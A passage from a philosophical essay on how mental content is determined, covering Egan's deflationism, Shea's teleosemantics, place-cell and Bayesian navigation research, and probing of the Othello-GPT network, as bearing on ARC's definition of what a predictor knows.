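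Egan worries that adding more conditions might make the relation so complicated that nobody could see why it, rather than some other relation, should determine what a state means. She doesn't claim to have proved that no naturalistic theory could work.

### What the explainer wants to know

Egan keeps one idea from these theories, that a state has to track what it is about. Saying that a system's states represent the Dow Jones index is justified only if they rise and fall with the market, which, barring an extraordinary coincidence, requires a causal connection. R has no such connection to the market, so nobody can correctly say that R means the Dow Jones index, whatever they want to explain.

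The capacity a theory is meant to explain narrows the choice further. A theorist of vision looks for properties that affect the light reaching the eye, while a theorist of reaching looks for the positions of objects and the angles of joints. Both also have to show how the animal uses the state in exercising the capacity. This still leaves several candidates for R, and for Egan the choice among them then depends on what the theorist is asking. In a discussion below her precis, she lists three purposes and three contents for the frog. We pair them in order in the first two columns below, and the third column follows from the second.

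| What the theorist wants to explain | Content of R | A strike at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| The frog's role in its environment | fly | mistake |
| How the process helps the frog survive | frog food | mistake |
| How the prey-catching mechanism works | small dark moving thing | no mistake |

A biologist could switch between these purposes without anything changing in the frog. On Egan's view, there is a fact about whether R misrepresents the pellet only once the biologist has settled on *fly* as the content. Egan deals with undetached fly parts more briefly. Theorists say "fly" because the public language they write in has a word for flies and treats them as ordinary objects.

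Orlandi objects that our inability to say exactly what an animal's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Orlandi also holds that some attributions are better than others, which Egan can accept, because tracking already rules out most attributions. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, objects more generally that deflationary views either misdescribe scientific practice or turn into some form of realism or eliminativism. A naturalistic theory that selected one of the candidates would be a much more serious problem for the indeterminacy argument, and Shea thinks he has one.

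### Shea's theory

Shea starts from what a system does and then asks which correlations explain how it manages to do it.

An output is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system produces it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Second, the output has been stabilized, or the system was deliberately designed to produce it. Evolution stabilizes an output by favouring ancestors that produced it, and learning does so through feedback. An output can also be stabilized by keeping an individual organism alive. Catching flies is a task function of the frog, since frogs can do it from many starting positions and are around today partly because their ancestors did it.

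The correlations can be weak. R carries information about a condition C if C is more probable given R than otherwise, that is, if P(C | R) > P(C). Suppose there is a fly at the relevant place at one moment in a thousand, but on nine out of ten occasions when R happens. Then R carries information that there is a fly. It also carries information about small dark moving things, and that correlation is stronger because those things include the pellets. And it carries information about the disjunction *fly or pellet*, which can never be less probable than *fly* alone.

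To choose among these, Shea asks which correlation plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the frog performs its task. We could explain why evolution kept the tongue strike by saying that R correlates with small dark moving things, but this would be puzzling until we added that such things are usually nutritious in this pond. R's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the same fact without that addition. On Shea's theory, a state that carries this "unmediated explanatory information" about a condition represents that condition.

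So the strongest correlation doesn't always determine the content. As a rough test, Shea suggests asking which correlation would most improve the frog's performance if it became stronger. If R got better at ignoring pellets, the frog would waste fewer strikes and catch more flies, but it would hardly eat any better if R got better at picking out small dark moving things, pellets included.

The theory also explains why R doesn't just mean that there is food somewhere nearby. Different cells send the tongue to different places, so we explain a successful strike better by saying that the cell's firing correlates with a fly at a particular place.

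### Egan's charge and Shea's reply

Egan thinks that we choose an unmediated explanation for pragmatic reasons. She points out that we can truthfully say that flies, small dark moving things, or nutritious flying objects set R off. All three statements describe objective dependence, and none of these relations is more direct than the others. If we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients, an explanation that mentions nutrients will be simpler and more transparent. But the preference for simple and transparent explanations is the theorist's, so a naturalistic theory can't use it to settle what R means.

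In his reply to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea says that "unmediated" describes what caused the tongue strike to persist, not how R comes to correlate with anything. A frog eats a fly, the fly nourishes it, and the frog survives to reproduce. The fly's being black plays no part in this. An explanation of the frog's survival could mention the color, but only by adding that most little black things there are flies. Shea compares this to a weighing scale, which responds to an object's mass and not its volume, even though heavier things are often bigger. He admits that explanations citing the real causes tend to be more transparent. Longer texts also tend to be harder to explain, but the number of words determines a text's length.

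Shea seems right about this. Egan's three statements are all about what makes R fire, while Shea's theory is about what made the strike worth keeping. Blackness helps explain only the firing, and that is true whether or not anyone is trying to explain frogs.

Shea's theory is less secure elsewhere. Of the three original candidates, it clearly rules out only *small dark moving thing*. Shea grants that it leaves open whether the content is the biological category *fly* or the ecological category *flying nutritious object*, and he suggests "flyish" as a loose word for what remains. To exclude *object worth eating*, he points out that the frog has other mechanisms for other prey, so saying that they all represent things worth eating would miss the differences between them. He calls the explanation in terms of flies "more perspicuous", which is the kind of advantage Egan regards as pragmatic.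 To keep R from meaning *non-poisonous fly in normal gravity*, he says that causal explanations don't generally mention every relevant detail, but he offers no general theory of why not.

Shea's fallback is that if causal explanation does depend on interests, then so do the properties that every other science relies on, and content is no worse off. That might satisfy a naturalist, but it would not help anyone who needs a single correct content for a predictor's states, because content would still depend on interests.

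### The case for one right answer

Teleological theorists can point out that we don't need to know anything about biologists to see that something is wrong when a frog fills its stomach with pellets. Frogs that ate only pellets would die. If the small dark things in ancestral ponds had all been pellets, this mechanism would not have survived, and if the nutritious things had been pale, a mechanism that caught them would have done well. Selection is a causal process, so the mechanism could have survived because its targets were nutritious and not because they were black, even if the two properties always went together in the past.

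A content based on this history also lets us explain successful behaviour by accurate representation and failure by misrepresentation. A frog that moves to a pond full of small dark things that aren't food does badly because R keeps misrepresenting them. If R meant *small dark moving thing*, it would be accurate every time, and we would have to explain the failure some other way. Shea argues that mere correlations can explain how a frog reliably produces an outcome, but not why some outcomes count as successes. It remains uncertain whether R means *fly* or *flying nutritious object*, but Shea thinks we shouldn't expect a mechanism this simple to distinguish them.

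But Neander, also a teleological theorist, would give a different answer. She ties content to what an animal can detect. If a frog snaps at a pellet, nothing in its detector has malfunctioned, so in her view there has been no error. She supports this with detailed work on toads, whose T5-2 cells respond to anything that moves like a worm, edible or not, and don't respond to food that moves differently. She concludes that the cells represent a moving wormlike stimulus at a location.

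The two approaches differ even more in a case that Paul Pietroski invented. Imaginary creatures called kimus are attracted to the red of the setting sun, so they climb hills at dusk. This keeps them away from snorfs, which hunt in the valleys and which kimus can't detect. Pietroski thinks it is obvious that kimus represent red, while Shea accepts that, if kimus are simple enough, they represent the direction free of snorfs.

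Shea rejects Neander's view partly because the scientists she cites want to explain how toads track their prey, which he distinguishes from explaining why the toads' behaviour succeeds. This disagreement strongly supports Egan's view. Shea and Neander are both careful theorists with the same facts about cells and evolution, but they assign different contents because they want to explain different things.

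Teleologists could still reply that there may be two objective relations here, one to whatever a state is built to detect and another to whatever made detecting it worthwhile. Our interests determine which relation we ask about, but not which things stand in it. A customs officer may care about a crate's weight and a removal firm about its volume, but neither decides what the weight or volume is. Shea similarly says of his own theory that our interests may affect whether we use this kind of explanation, but the property it refers to exists anyway. If this is right, Egan's conclusion about the frog is true but much less worrying, because once we said which relation we meant, most of the answer would depend on facts independent of our interests.

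### Does the frog know there is a fly?

The argument so far has been about what R means. Saying that the frog's knowledge also depends on our interests is a further step.

Knowledge has to be true, so whether a state counts as knowledge can depend on its content. When the frog strikes at a pellet, it can't know that there is a fly there, but it might know that there is a small dark moving thing there. The choice of content can matter even when every candidate is true. Suppose an experimenter has filled the pond with moving pellets, and the frog happens to strike at the only fly. R is accurate by luck if it means *fly*, but not if it means *small dark moving thing*, and most philosophers deny that lucky accuracy is enough for knowledge. So if only an explainer's purpose determines which of these contents R has, nothing else determines whether R is a good candidate for knowledge of its content.

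That is weaker than saying that the frog's knowledge depends on our interests, because the frog can have a state with a content without knowing anything. Plants have internal clocks, and some philosophers think these clocks represent the time, but people don't usually say that a daisy knows it is noon. Shea's theory sets aside beliefs and desires and covers only simpler states such as R. Chirimuuta's *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal* opens with a passage in which Wilfrid Sellars denies that facts about knowledge can be fully analysed into facts of other kinds. If Sellars was right, then even with a perfect theory of content we would still have something to decide before we could call R knowledge.

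Egan's book discusses belief directly. As Orlandi reports it, Egan regards common-sense psychology as a social practice in which we predict what people will do from their beliefs and also hold them to it. She also thinks it is shallow, meaning that using it doesn't commit us to any view of how the brain realizes beliefs. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes inside them, much as we use a number to pick out a temperature, without supposing that the complex is structured like a sentence. Orlandi objects that we also need to distinguish believing that it's raining from hoping that it is, and asks what, for beliefs, would correspond to the choice between temperature scales.

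Egan has an answer to the second question, or at least an example. Suppose Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate on a planet where the rivers contain a different liquid, "twater", that looks and tastes like water. We say that Oscar thinks about water and his twin thinks about twater. In a passage quoted in *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she says the two contents can pick out the same inner causes, much as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature. The review objects that 212°F and 100°C both refer to the boiling point of water, while water and twater are different substances.

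Egan could answer that she is comparing the temperature with the state inside the twins, which is the same in both. But the objection is stronger for knowledge than for belief. An object at 100°C is also at 212°F, so changing the scale never makes a correct reading incorrect. Changing the gloss on R from *small dark moving thing* to *fly* can make a correct representation incorrect. Either gloss is enough to predict what the frog will do next, because it strikes in both cases, but we have to choose between them to judge whether it has got something right.

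### The bank on Saturday

Philosophers have other reasons for thinking that knowledge depends on interests, which are easy to confuse with Egan's. Suppose Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday afternoon with a cheque to pay in and sees a long queue. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she thinks about coming back tomorrow. If the cheque isn't urgent, it seems fine for her to say that she knows the bank will be open. Now suppose that she will miss a mortgage payment unless she pays the cheque in by Saturday. Her memory is just as good, and the bank will in fact be open, but it now seems right for her to say that she doesn't know and had better check.

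Keith DeRose, who introduced a case like this one, explains it by the meaning of the word "know". The word sets a higher standard in some conversations than in others, much as "tall" does when we turn from children to basketball players. Jason Stanley explains it by what the knower has at stake. On his view, when Hannah has more to lose from an error, she needs better evidence to know.

DeRose and Stanley disagree about what other people can truly say. Suppose Hannah's brother, who has nothing to lose and hasn't heard about the mortgage, says that Hannah knows the bank will be open. On DeRose's view, what he says can be true even though Hannah also speaks truly when she says "I don't know", because her brother is using a lower standard. On Stanley's view, what he says is false, since only Hannah's stakes matter.

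Both accounts agree on what Hannah does or doesn't know, which is that the bank will be open on Saturday. The dispute is about how good her evidence has to be. Egan's account raises a different question, which is what content the state has. Raising the standard for R would mean requiring it to be right 99 times in 100 instead of nine times in ten, but we couldn't count the times it was right without first choosing between *fly* and *small dark moving thing*. A starving frog has more at stake, but that doesn't determine R's content or whether a pellet makes R inaccurate.

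This matters for ARC because a reporter could handle varying standards by giving probabilities. If it gives a 97% chance that the diamond is in the vault, the owner can decide whether 97% is enough. But it can only give a probability for a definite claim.

### What a predictor is supposed to be able to do

In her precis, Egan counts an organism's knowing where an object is among the capacities that theorists set out to explain. She doesn't usually derive such knowledge from the content of the animal's inner states. We see a frog catch flies, describe it as knowing where they are, and then look for the mechanism. We attribute content afterwards, to connect the mechanism with that description.

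The explanation-based definition works in the opposite direction, starting from an explanation of successful predictions and trying to infer what the predictor knows. This makes less difference for frogs than it might seem. If we want to explain how the frog knows where the fly is, *fly* is the obvious content to assign. The frog's behaviour and its need for food are reasons to start there, though someone interested in eyes might start elsewhere.

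This matters more for a machine that only predicts. Suppose engineers point a camera at the pond and train a network to predict the next frame of video. One of the network's states, N, correlates with the presence of a fly at a particular place. A full explanation of how the network predicts frames wouldn't have to start by assuming that it knows where the flies are. An ecologist who wants to count insects might describe N as representing a fly, while an engineer who wants to compress the video might describe it as representing a moving speck. The network doesn't eat anything or flee from anything, so we can't use its way of life to decide which description fits better.

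Shea's theory can cover artificial networks as well as animals, since feedback and design can both give a system task functions, and Shea mentions that the right correlations can develop during an artificial network's training. The network's task function would presumably be to produce frames that match the recording. Its states could still represent more than future pixels, because Shea allows for intermediate steps. In his account of a visual system that works out which way an object is moving, earlier states represent colour and local motion because those conditions help explain how the final state comes to correlate with the object's movement. Similarly, N could represent something in the pond if the network uses N to work out where the dark pixels will be next.

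It is harder to argue that N represents a fly. Training rewarded accurate frames, and a pellet that moved like a fly would have produced the same frames. A fly's nutritional value had no effect on the network's error, so *frog food* loses the advantage it had in the frog's case. *Small dark moving thing*, which Shea excluded because blackness played no part in feeding frogs, becomes a strong candidate, since darkness and movement do affect the pixels. *Fly* remains a candidate only because being a fly affects how the speck moves. Teleological theorists drew their best argument about the frog from its history, but N's history supports a different content, even though the fly is the same.

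Another of Shea's frog examples suggests a more hopeful answer for ARC. The frog lives in a rainforest and spawns in small pools of water, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. It finds the pools by the plants' look, smell and usual location. On Dan Ryder's theory, certain states represent whatever explains the regularities in their input, and Shea takes this to imply that the frog represents pitcher plants. Shea himself thinks it represents water, because spawning succeeds in any suitable pool, with or without a plant around it. The conditions an animal needs to succeed may differ from the source of the patterns it detects.

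This objection to Ryder is much weaker for a pure predictor, which succeeds just by finding and using the patterns. A network trained on footage of the rainforest would predict better if it kept track of pitcher plants, because they explain why certain shapes keep appearing together. So on a naturalistic theory, the network might well have states that represent things in the forest and not just pixels. But if every plant in the footage was real, a state for *pitcher plant* and a state for *thing that looks and moves like a pitcher plant on camera* would have earned the same score in training.

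## The rat's place cells and whether content explains anything

The challenge to ARC fails at its second step if content about the world helps explain why an animal or a predictor succeeds. The simplified frog is a poor test of whether it does. Egan's critics often cite research on how rats navigate. Neuroscientists in that field have talked about representations since the 1970s and have learned a great deal.

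### Cells that fire in one place

By 1970, researchers knew that rats with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, navigate badly. As Bechtel (2014) recounts in *Investigating neural representations*, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky then recorded from 76 cells in the hippocampus. Eight fired only, or most strongly, when the rat was on a particular part of a platform and facing a particular way. In 1976, O'Keefe let rats run around a maze with three arms and found that 26 of 50 cells responded mainly to where the rat was. He called such cells *place cells*. The region where a place cell fires is its *place field*.

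Cells that fired in one arm of a maze still fired when O'Keefe replaced the arm with another of the same size, which suggests they weren't just responding to its smell. They also fired in the dark. He and a colleague later mounted four cues on the wall of an enclosure. Two were often enough to keep the place fields normal, but without any of them the cells fired equally everywhere. Muller and Kubie put rats in a grey cylinder whose only landmark was a white card. When they moved the card a quarter of the way round, the place fields moved round by the same amount, with one exception. So the cells seem to follow the rat's position relative to its landmarks, without depending on any one sight or smell.

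### Making mice lick in the wrong place

These experiments show what makes place cells fire, but not what the firing does. To find out, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) made the cells fire in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. Mice ran along a two-metre virtual track with their heads clamped under a microscope. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds in a reward zone and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial. The mice got about 61% of trials right.

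The neurons carried one protein that glowed when they were active and another that made them fire when a laser hit them. In each session, the team recorded about 600 cells and found place fields in about 140. As the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track, they stimulated cells whose fields lay in the reward zone. On average only about 15 of these cells responded, but the mice licked more at that point, well before the reward zone (p = 0.0098, over 12 sessions with 8 mice). Licking increased more in sessions where more of the cells responded, though this accounted for only about a third of the variation. Stimulating a larger number of cells without place fields did not increase licking there.

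Another of the team's results counts against the idea that the reward-zone cells simply trigger licking. When the team stimulated cells whose fields lay near the start of the track, the mice didn't lick more in the middle, and they spent more time beyond the reward zone than before. We would expect this if the mice took themselves to be further back than they were.

We naturally say that the laser made the mice wrong about where they were. We can also say that reward-zone cells normally fire in the reward zone and help cause the licking there, and that the laser made these cells fire elsewhere. The second description seems to include every cause in the first. Egan thinks content looks causally relevant because it picks out a salient part of a causal process. Saying that the frog's state means *fly* draws attention to what normally causes the state, while saying it means *frog food* draws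 attention to what the state leads to. For the mouse, the corresponding contents might be *reward zone* and *time to lick*.

The mice were also never physically in the reward zone, because they stayed in place while the track appeared on a screen. If a reward-zone cell represents the mouse's position on the virtual track, its firing is correct when the screen shows the reward zone and mistaken when the laser sets it off early. If it represents the mouse's position in the room, its firing is mistaken both times. Which firings we count as mistakes depends on which position we say the cell represents, but we would explain the licking the same way in either case.

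### Steering by thought

*Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (Lai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) presents a harder case for anyone who wants to replace content with correlation. Rats ran on a spherical treadmill to a series of goals in a virtual arena. After about 40 minutes, the team used recordings of each rat's place cells to train a neural network to decode its position. Then they disconnected the treadmill, so that the rat could move through the arena only by changing the decoder's output.

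Three rats managed this, reaching a goal in 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 when running. A fourth failed. To check that the three weren't just wandering, the team shuffled the goals and found that the same paths would have taken much longer to reach them. In another task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and the decoder moved an object instead. The rats could bring the object to a goal and hold it there for several seconds, often without moving the treadmill. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, rats learned to produce the patterns for places the experimenters had chosen, without a cue.

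During the object task, the cells' firing didn't correlate with the rat's position, because the rat was always at the centre. It seems right to say that the rat had the goal in mind. A deflationist can still describe this, at greater length, using only correlations and effects: certain firing patterns correlate with certain places when the rat runs, the rat can also produce those patterns elsewhere, and it does so when this brings a reward.

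The object task also shows how interpreting a state by its past correlations can go wrong. The decoder had learned to identify the rat's location and did so well on the running data, but in the object task it would have been wrong nearly all the time. The running data alone couldn't show whether the cells tracked the rat's location or the place it had in mind, because the two were mostly the same.

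### What the researchers were looking for

Bechtel argues that nobody would have done this research except to find out what the cells represent. In 1978, O'Keefe and his colleague explicitly asked whether a place cell responds to a stimulus or signals the place itself. Other researchers changed the enclosures and got confusing results. In some studies, turning off the lights hardly affected the place fields, but putting a rat into a familiar enclosure that was already dark changed about half of them. Bechtel thinks researchers persevered because they wanted to know the content. He adds that once they had assigned a content, they knew what to look for next, including where the information came from and what other cells the system must contain. In 1996, for example, O'Keefe and Burgess used a model to predict cells that would fire when a wall was at a certain distance from the rat, and they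 and their colleagues found such cells in 2009.

Egan replies that the achievement was finding out which conditions make the cells fire and how the firing controls behaviour. Once researchers know that, calling the firing representation adds nothing of theoretical importance. She accepts that, until then, guesses about content can guide research.

Her reply fits the experiments well. O'Keefe tested whether the firing depended on light, smell or particular landmarks, and "the place itself" was a good summary of what he found. Bechtel's evidence is mainly about what researchers were committed to, and he says he hasn't addressed whether they are right to think there are representations in the brain. The idea of representation could have led them to a theory that doesn't need it.

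Mace and Roskies think that the idea is harder to remove. They say experimenters provisionally assign a content to a neural signal, then keep revising the content, the vehicle and its function together. Experimenters may begin with a single cell's firing rate and end with the timing of its spikes, or with a whole population of cells. Place cells provide an example. When Leutgeb and colleagues changed an enclosure's colour or shape but left it in the same room, the cells kept their place fields, but their firing rates often changed about tenfold. When identical enclosures were in different rooms, the fields changed as well. Leutgeb and colleagues concluded that which cells fire carries information about location, while how fast they fire carries information about other features of the setting. There seems to be little reason to separate these two vehicles without having two contents in mind.

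Mace and Roskies conclude that Egan's combination of views is unstable, and that she must become either a pragmatist about vehicles too or a realist about content. In her reply on Brains Blog, Egan says that content can help us discover a vehicle without being essential to it. This seems right, and Mace and Roskies concede that a complete theory of a piece of brain tissue might be purely causal. They object that such a theory would leave out how the science works. But the explanation-based definition refers to the explanation of a predictor's success, not to how anyone found that explanation.

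The reader who commented on Egan's precis made a related objection, that we can't choose the relevant correlations without already interpreting what the system is doing. James Ranck, another early researcher, had warned that a neuron's firing might reflect an animal's drives or the level of some substance in its blood, but O'Keefe looked at position because he wanted to explain navigation. The reader added that even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation, since we could describe the same processes purely chemically. Egan answers that theorists test hypotheses about what the internal states track without assuming that the states mean anything. O'Keefe's interest in navigation may explain why he checked the rats' positions, but 26 of his 50 cells followed those positions regardless of his interest.

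### A bias towards slow speeds

Michael Rescorla's objection comes from a different part of cognitive science, where theorists describe perception and movement as inference using Bayes' theorem. One of his examples in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (Rescorla, 2025) is *dead reckoning*, which means keeping track of your position from your own movement. People who do this often overshoot their target. The older explanation was that they gradually lose track of the distance they have covered. In a newer model, which fits the data better, they start with a *prior* (a set of probabilities assigned before the evidence comes in) that favours slow speeds.

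Suppose you are walking at 2 metres per second, and your navigation system assigns probabilities to only two speeds. It multiplies the prior probability of each speed by the probability of the current sensory signal at that speed, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Speed | Prior | Probability of the signal | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.6 |
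| 2 m/s | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

The average speed, weighted by the updated probabilities, is 1.4 metres per second. After ten seconds, your system estimates that you have gone 14 metres, but you have gone 20. If you were aiming for a spot 14 metres away, you have overshot it by 6 metres.

Rescorla points out that this explanation refers to content at every stage. You overshoot only if you have a goal, your estimate is inaccurate, and the prior is about speed. The mathematics alone doesn't determine that the prior is about speed, because the same probabilities could describe a prior about size or distance. The mathematical function for the same prior also changes with our units, since ten metres per second is about 32.8 feet per second. Rescorla concludes that the mathematical description is a product of our conventions, and that the state's being about certain speeds explains the overshooting.

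Egan has two replies. The first is that Bayesian models don't yet specify vehicles, which she thinks leaves open whether content is essential to them or a gloss. The second is that the models, taken literally, describe the brain as computing an approximation to what Bayes' theorem requires. Treating this as a matter of convention would be like thinking that anyone who says a device adds must also hold that it uses base 10.

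Rescorla rejects both replies. He says that priors and updated probabilities are internal states that come between input and output, and that there is evidence they exist. In one experiment on dead reckoning, people's estimates drifted towards the average of the distances they had recently covered, even though they got almost no feedback. A prior that adjusts to experience would explain this. Neuroscientists have also suggested how neurons might encode such states. In one scheme, each neuron's spikes are votes for a particular value, so the weighted average of the votes gives the estimate, and more spikes in total mean more certainty. As for base 10, Rescorla agrees that writing numbers differently doesn't change which function an adder computes, but holds that changing the units of speed does change the function being computed.

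He is right about the units, since we can't explain where someone will stop if we know only that their navigation system has estimated a speed of 5. But facts about causes and effects could supply what is missing. Suppose you always walk at 2 metres per second and your system always produces the state we labelled "1.4". That state correlates with a speed of 2, so going by correlation alone, your system hasn't underestimated anything. We find the error in the state's effects. When your target is 14 metres away, the state keeps you walking for ten seconds, which would be right at 1.4 metres per second, but at 2 metres per second you get there in seven. This mismatch explains why you overshoot, and we can describe it without deciding what the state is about.

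Egan would still need to identify the prior in a real model without mentioning speed, and Rescorla complains that she hasn't done so in a single case. We can already replace talk of place cells' content with an account of what makes the cells fire and what they control. Egan is relying on a similar account for Bayesian models, but nobody has written one yet.

### Taking something for a sphere

In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen also looks at what a state does, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Suppose a lighting effect looks exactly like a sphere, so the visual system performs the same computation on both and ends up in the same state, C. When something produces C, people cup their hands to pick it up, and they expect it to roll if it is on a slope. They have learned that spheres roll, not that everything that looks like a sphere does, and they can tell a sphere from the lighting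 effect by touch. So they expect the thing to roll because they take it for a sphere.

Matthen thinks that if people respond this way innately, the content *sphere* belongs to the visual system and isn't just a theorist's commentary. He compares the mathematical and cognitive descriptions to two explanations of bird migration, one of how birds navigate and one of why migrating helps them survive. Biologists want both explanations, and neither replaces the other.

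Egan could say that C causes a grasp that suits spheres, and that it is linked to whatever state people are in when they feel a ball. This restates Matthen's explanation in terms of control. But his example still shows that responses can rule out contents that correlations leave open. The lighting effect produces C just as reliably as a real sphere does, but cupping your hands works only on the sphere, whatever the theorist is interested in.

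In a 2026 review, Orlandi asks why attributions of content work so well. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we pick out the state that makes them take an umbrella, not one that makes them laugh. A realist can say this is because the person is related to a representation of the rain. For the rats, Egan can say simply that the decoder worked because the patterns correlated with places when the rats ran, and because the rats could produce them again. A realist might answer that this is what it means for the patterns to represent places. The two sides then agree about what explains the decoder's success, but still disagree about whether those facts give each state one content or leave several for us to choose from.

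### Two versions of the definition

If content does explain success, we could find out what a predictor knows from the explanation of its success. An explanation of your overshooting would cite an estimate of 1.4 metres per second, so your system represented your speed as 1.4 metres per second. Similarly, if the best explanation of why the predicted footage was accurate cited a state that represents the diamond, a reporter should translate that state as being about the diamond. The second step of the challenge would then be false, and ARC's definition could stay as it is.

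Even if a trained predictor's states have contents that explain its success, those contents might be hard to identify. Rescorla says that we usually find out what a Bayesian model's states are about by reading the text that accompanies the equations. A trained predictor has weights but no accompanying text, so we would need some other way to find out what its states are about.

If only correlation and control explain success, the definition has to leave out content. It might say that a predictor knows whether p when:

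- one of its states went with p in the conditions where it was trained; and
- the state affects the predictions in a way that made them more accurate because it went with p.

This is close to ARC's suggestion that some feature of the computation should correlate with the fact in question and be responsible for the lower loss. The only interest it assumes is in explaining why the predictions succeed, and ARC has already stated that interest.

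Several conditions can meet this definition at once. Researchers can rule some out by intervening, as Robinson and colleagues did when they stimulated the start-zone cells, and they can intervene on artificial networks too. But a mouse can lick, stop or run on, and a person can try to pick up a sphere that isn't there, whereas a pure predictor only predicts footage. A perfect replica would look the same on camera as the diamond, so the definition would count the predictor as knowing both whether there is a diamond on the pedestal and whether there is something there that looks like one. If a thief swapped the diamond for a replica, the same state would suggest a false answer to the first question and a true answer to the second.

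## A network that plays Othello and two descriptions of its board

Unlike ARC's imaginary vault, Othello-GPT is real, and researchers can check its answers. It takes the moves made so far in a game of Othello and predicts which moves could come next. Nobody told it the rules or showed it a board. Researchers can read and change every activation in the network, whereas the experimenters who stimulated mouse place cells reached only about 15 cells at a time. Two teams have described the same activations in different terms, so we can see how much depends on the choice of description.

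### Learning from lists of moves

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board of 64 squares. It starts with four discs in the middle, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received only the name of the square played at each turn. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check that the network wasn't just memorizing games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another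 copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The team then looked for the board inside the network using *probes*. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as what is on square D5, from the network's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. A nonlinear probe first passes the activations through an extra layer, so it can combine them in more complicated ways.

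Li and colleagues used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Only about 47% of the squares had discs, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The linear probes therefore recovered very little information about colour. The nonlinear probes had an error rate of only 1.7% at the best layer.

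*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the common worry that the nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself. Li and colleagues controlled for this by applying the same kind of probe to an untrained network, whose activations still preserve some information about the moves. The probe was wrong at least 25% of the time, so most of its accuracy on the trained network must be due to the network's training.

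Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, because the activations could correlate with the board without affecting the predictions. To test this, the team *intervened* by adjusting the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then ran the remaining layers. They had to repeat the change at several layers, because the next layer partly undid it. Then they compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

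### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether a disc was "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, rather than for its colour. A linear probe for this got 99.6% of squares right at the best layer, while a linear probe for colour never got above 75%.

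The interventions became simpler too. To change one of "your" discs into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Erasing a disc the same way left 0.02. They also found that some of the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, attended only to one player's moves, and others only to the other player's. These heads switched between odd and even moves at each turn.

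The first two moves of a game show how the two descriptions are related. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5, which traps D5. White replies with C4, which traps D4. In the table, "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move.

| Square | Colour after C5 | Owner after C5 (white to move) | Colour after C4 | Owner after C4 (black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
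| C4 | empty | empty | white | yours |
| C5 | black | yours | black | mine |
| D4 | black | yours | white | yours |
| D5 | black | yours | black | mine |
| E4 | white | mine | white | yours |
| E5 | black | yours | black | mine |

White's move changes the colour of one disc, D4, which is also the only disc already on the board whose owner label stays the same. The other four keep their colours, but their labels switch between "mine" and "yours".

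Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description into the other. Let *c* be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let *o* be 1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for empty. Then *o* = *t* × *c* and, because *t* × *t* is always 1, *c* = *t* × *o*. After black's first move, D5 holds a black disc and white is about to move, so *c* = 1 and *t* = −1. This gives *o* = −1, which means "yours".

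This would also explain why the first team needed a nonlinear probe. If the activations contain *o* and *t* as separate quantities, a linear probe for black would give each disc a score of the form *ao* + *bt* + *k*. A disc is black if *o* and *t* are both 1 or both −1, and white if they differ. The scores for the two black cases add up to 2*k*, and so do the scores for the two white cases, so no choice of weights can score both kinds of black disc higher than both kinds of white disc. A nonlinear probe can multiply *o* by *t*, at least approximately, and so recover the colour.

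An intervention on a single position doesn't favour either description. After black's first move, white can play C4, C6 or E6. If we edit D5 so that it belongs to white, the legal moves become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. A network unaffected by the edit would make four errors, by still predicting C6 and by missing B5, D3 and F5. We could say that the edit changed D5 from black to white, or from "yours" to "mine". We can distinguish the two descriptions by using the same vector on another turn. The vector that makes D5 white when white is about to move makes it black when black is about to move, so it assigns the square to the player about to move rather than to a fixed colour.

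### Does the network have a board?

Several later studies support the idea that the network keeps track of a board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of the game with different rules, and linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked in all of them. When a network had learned two variants, a probe trained on one could edit the board in the other almost as well as that variant's own probe. In another experiment, one of the two games had the usual rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03. After applying the rotation that best aligned them at each layer, it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

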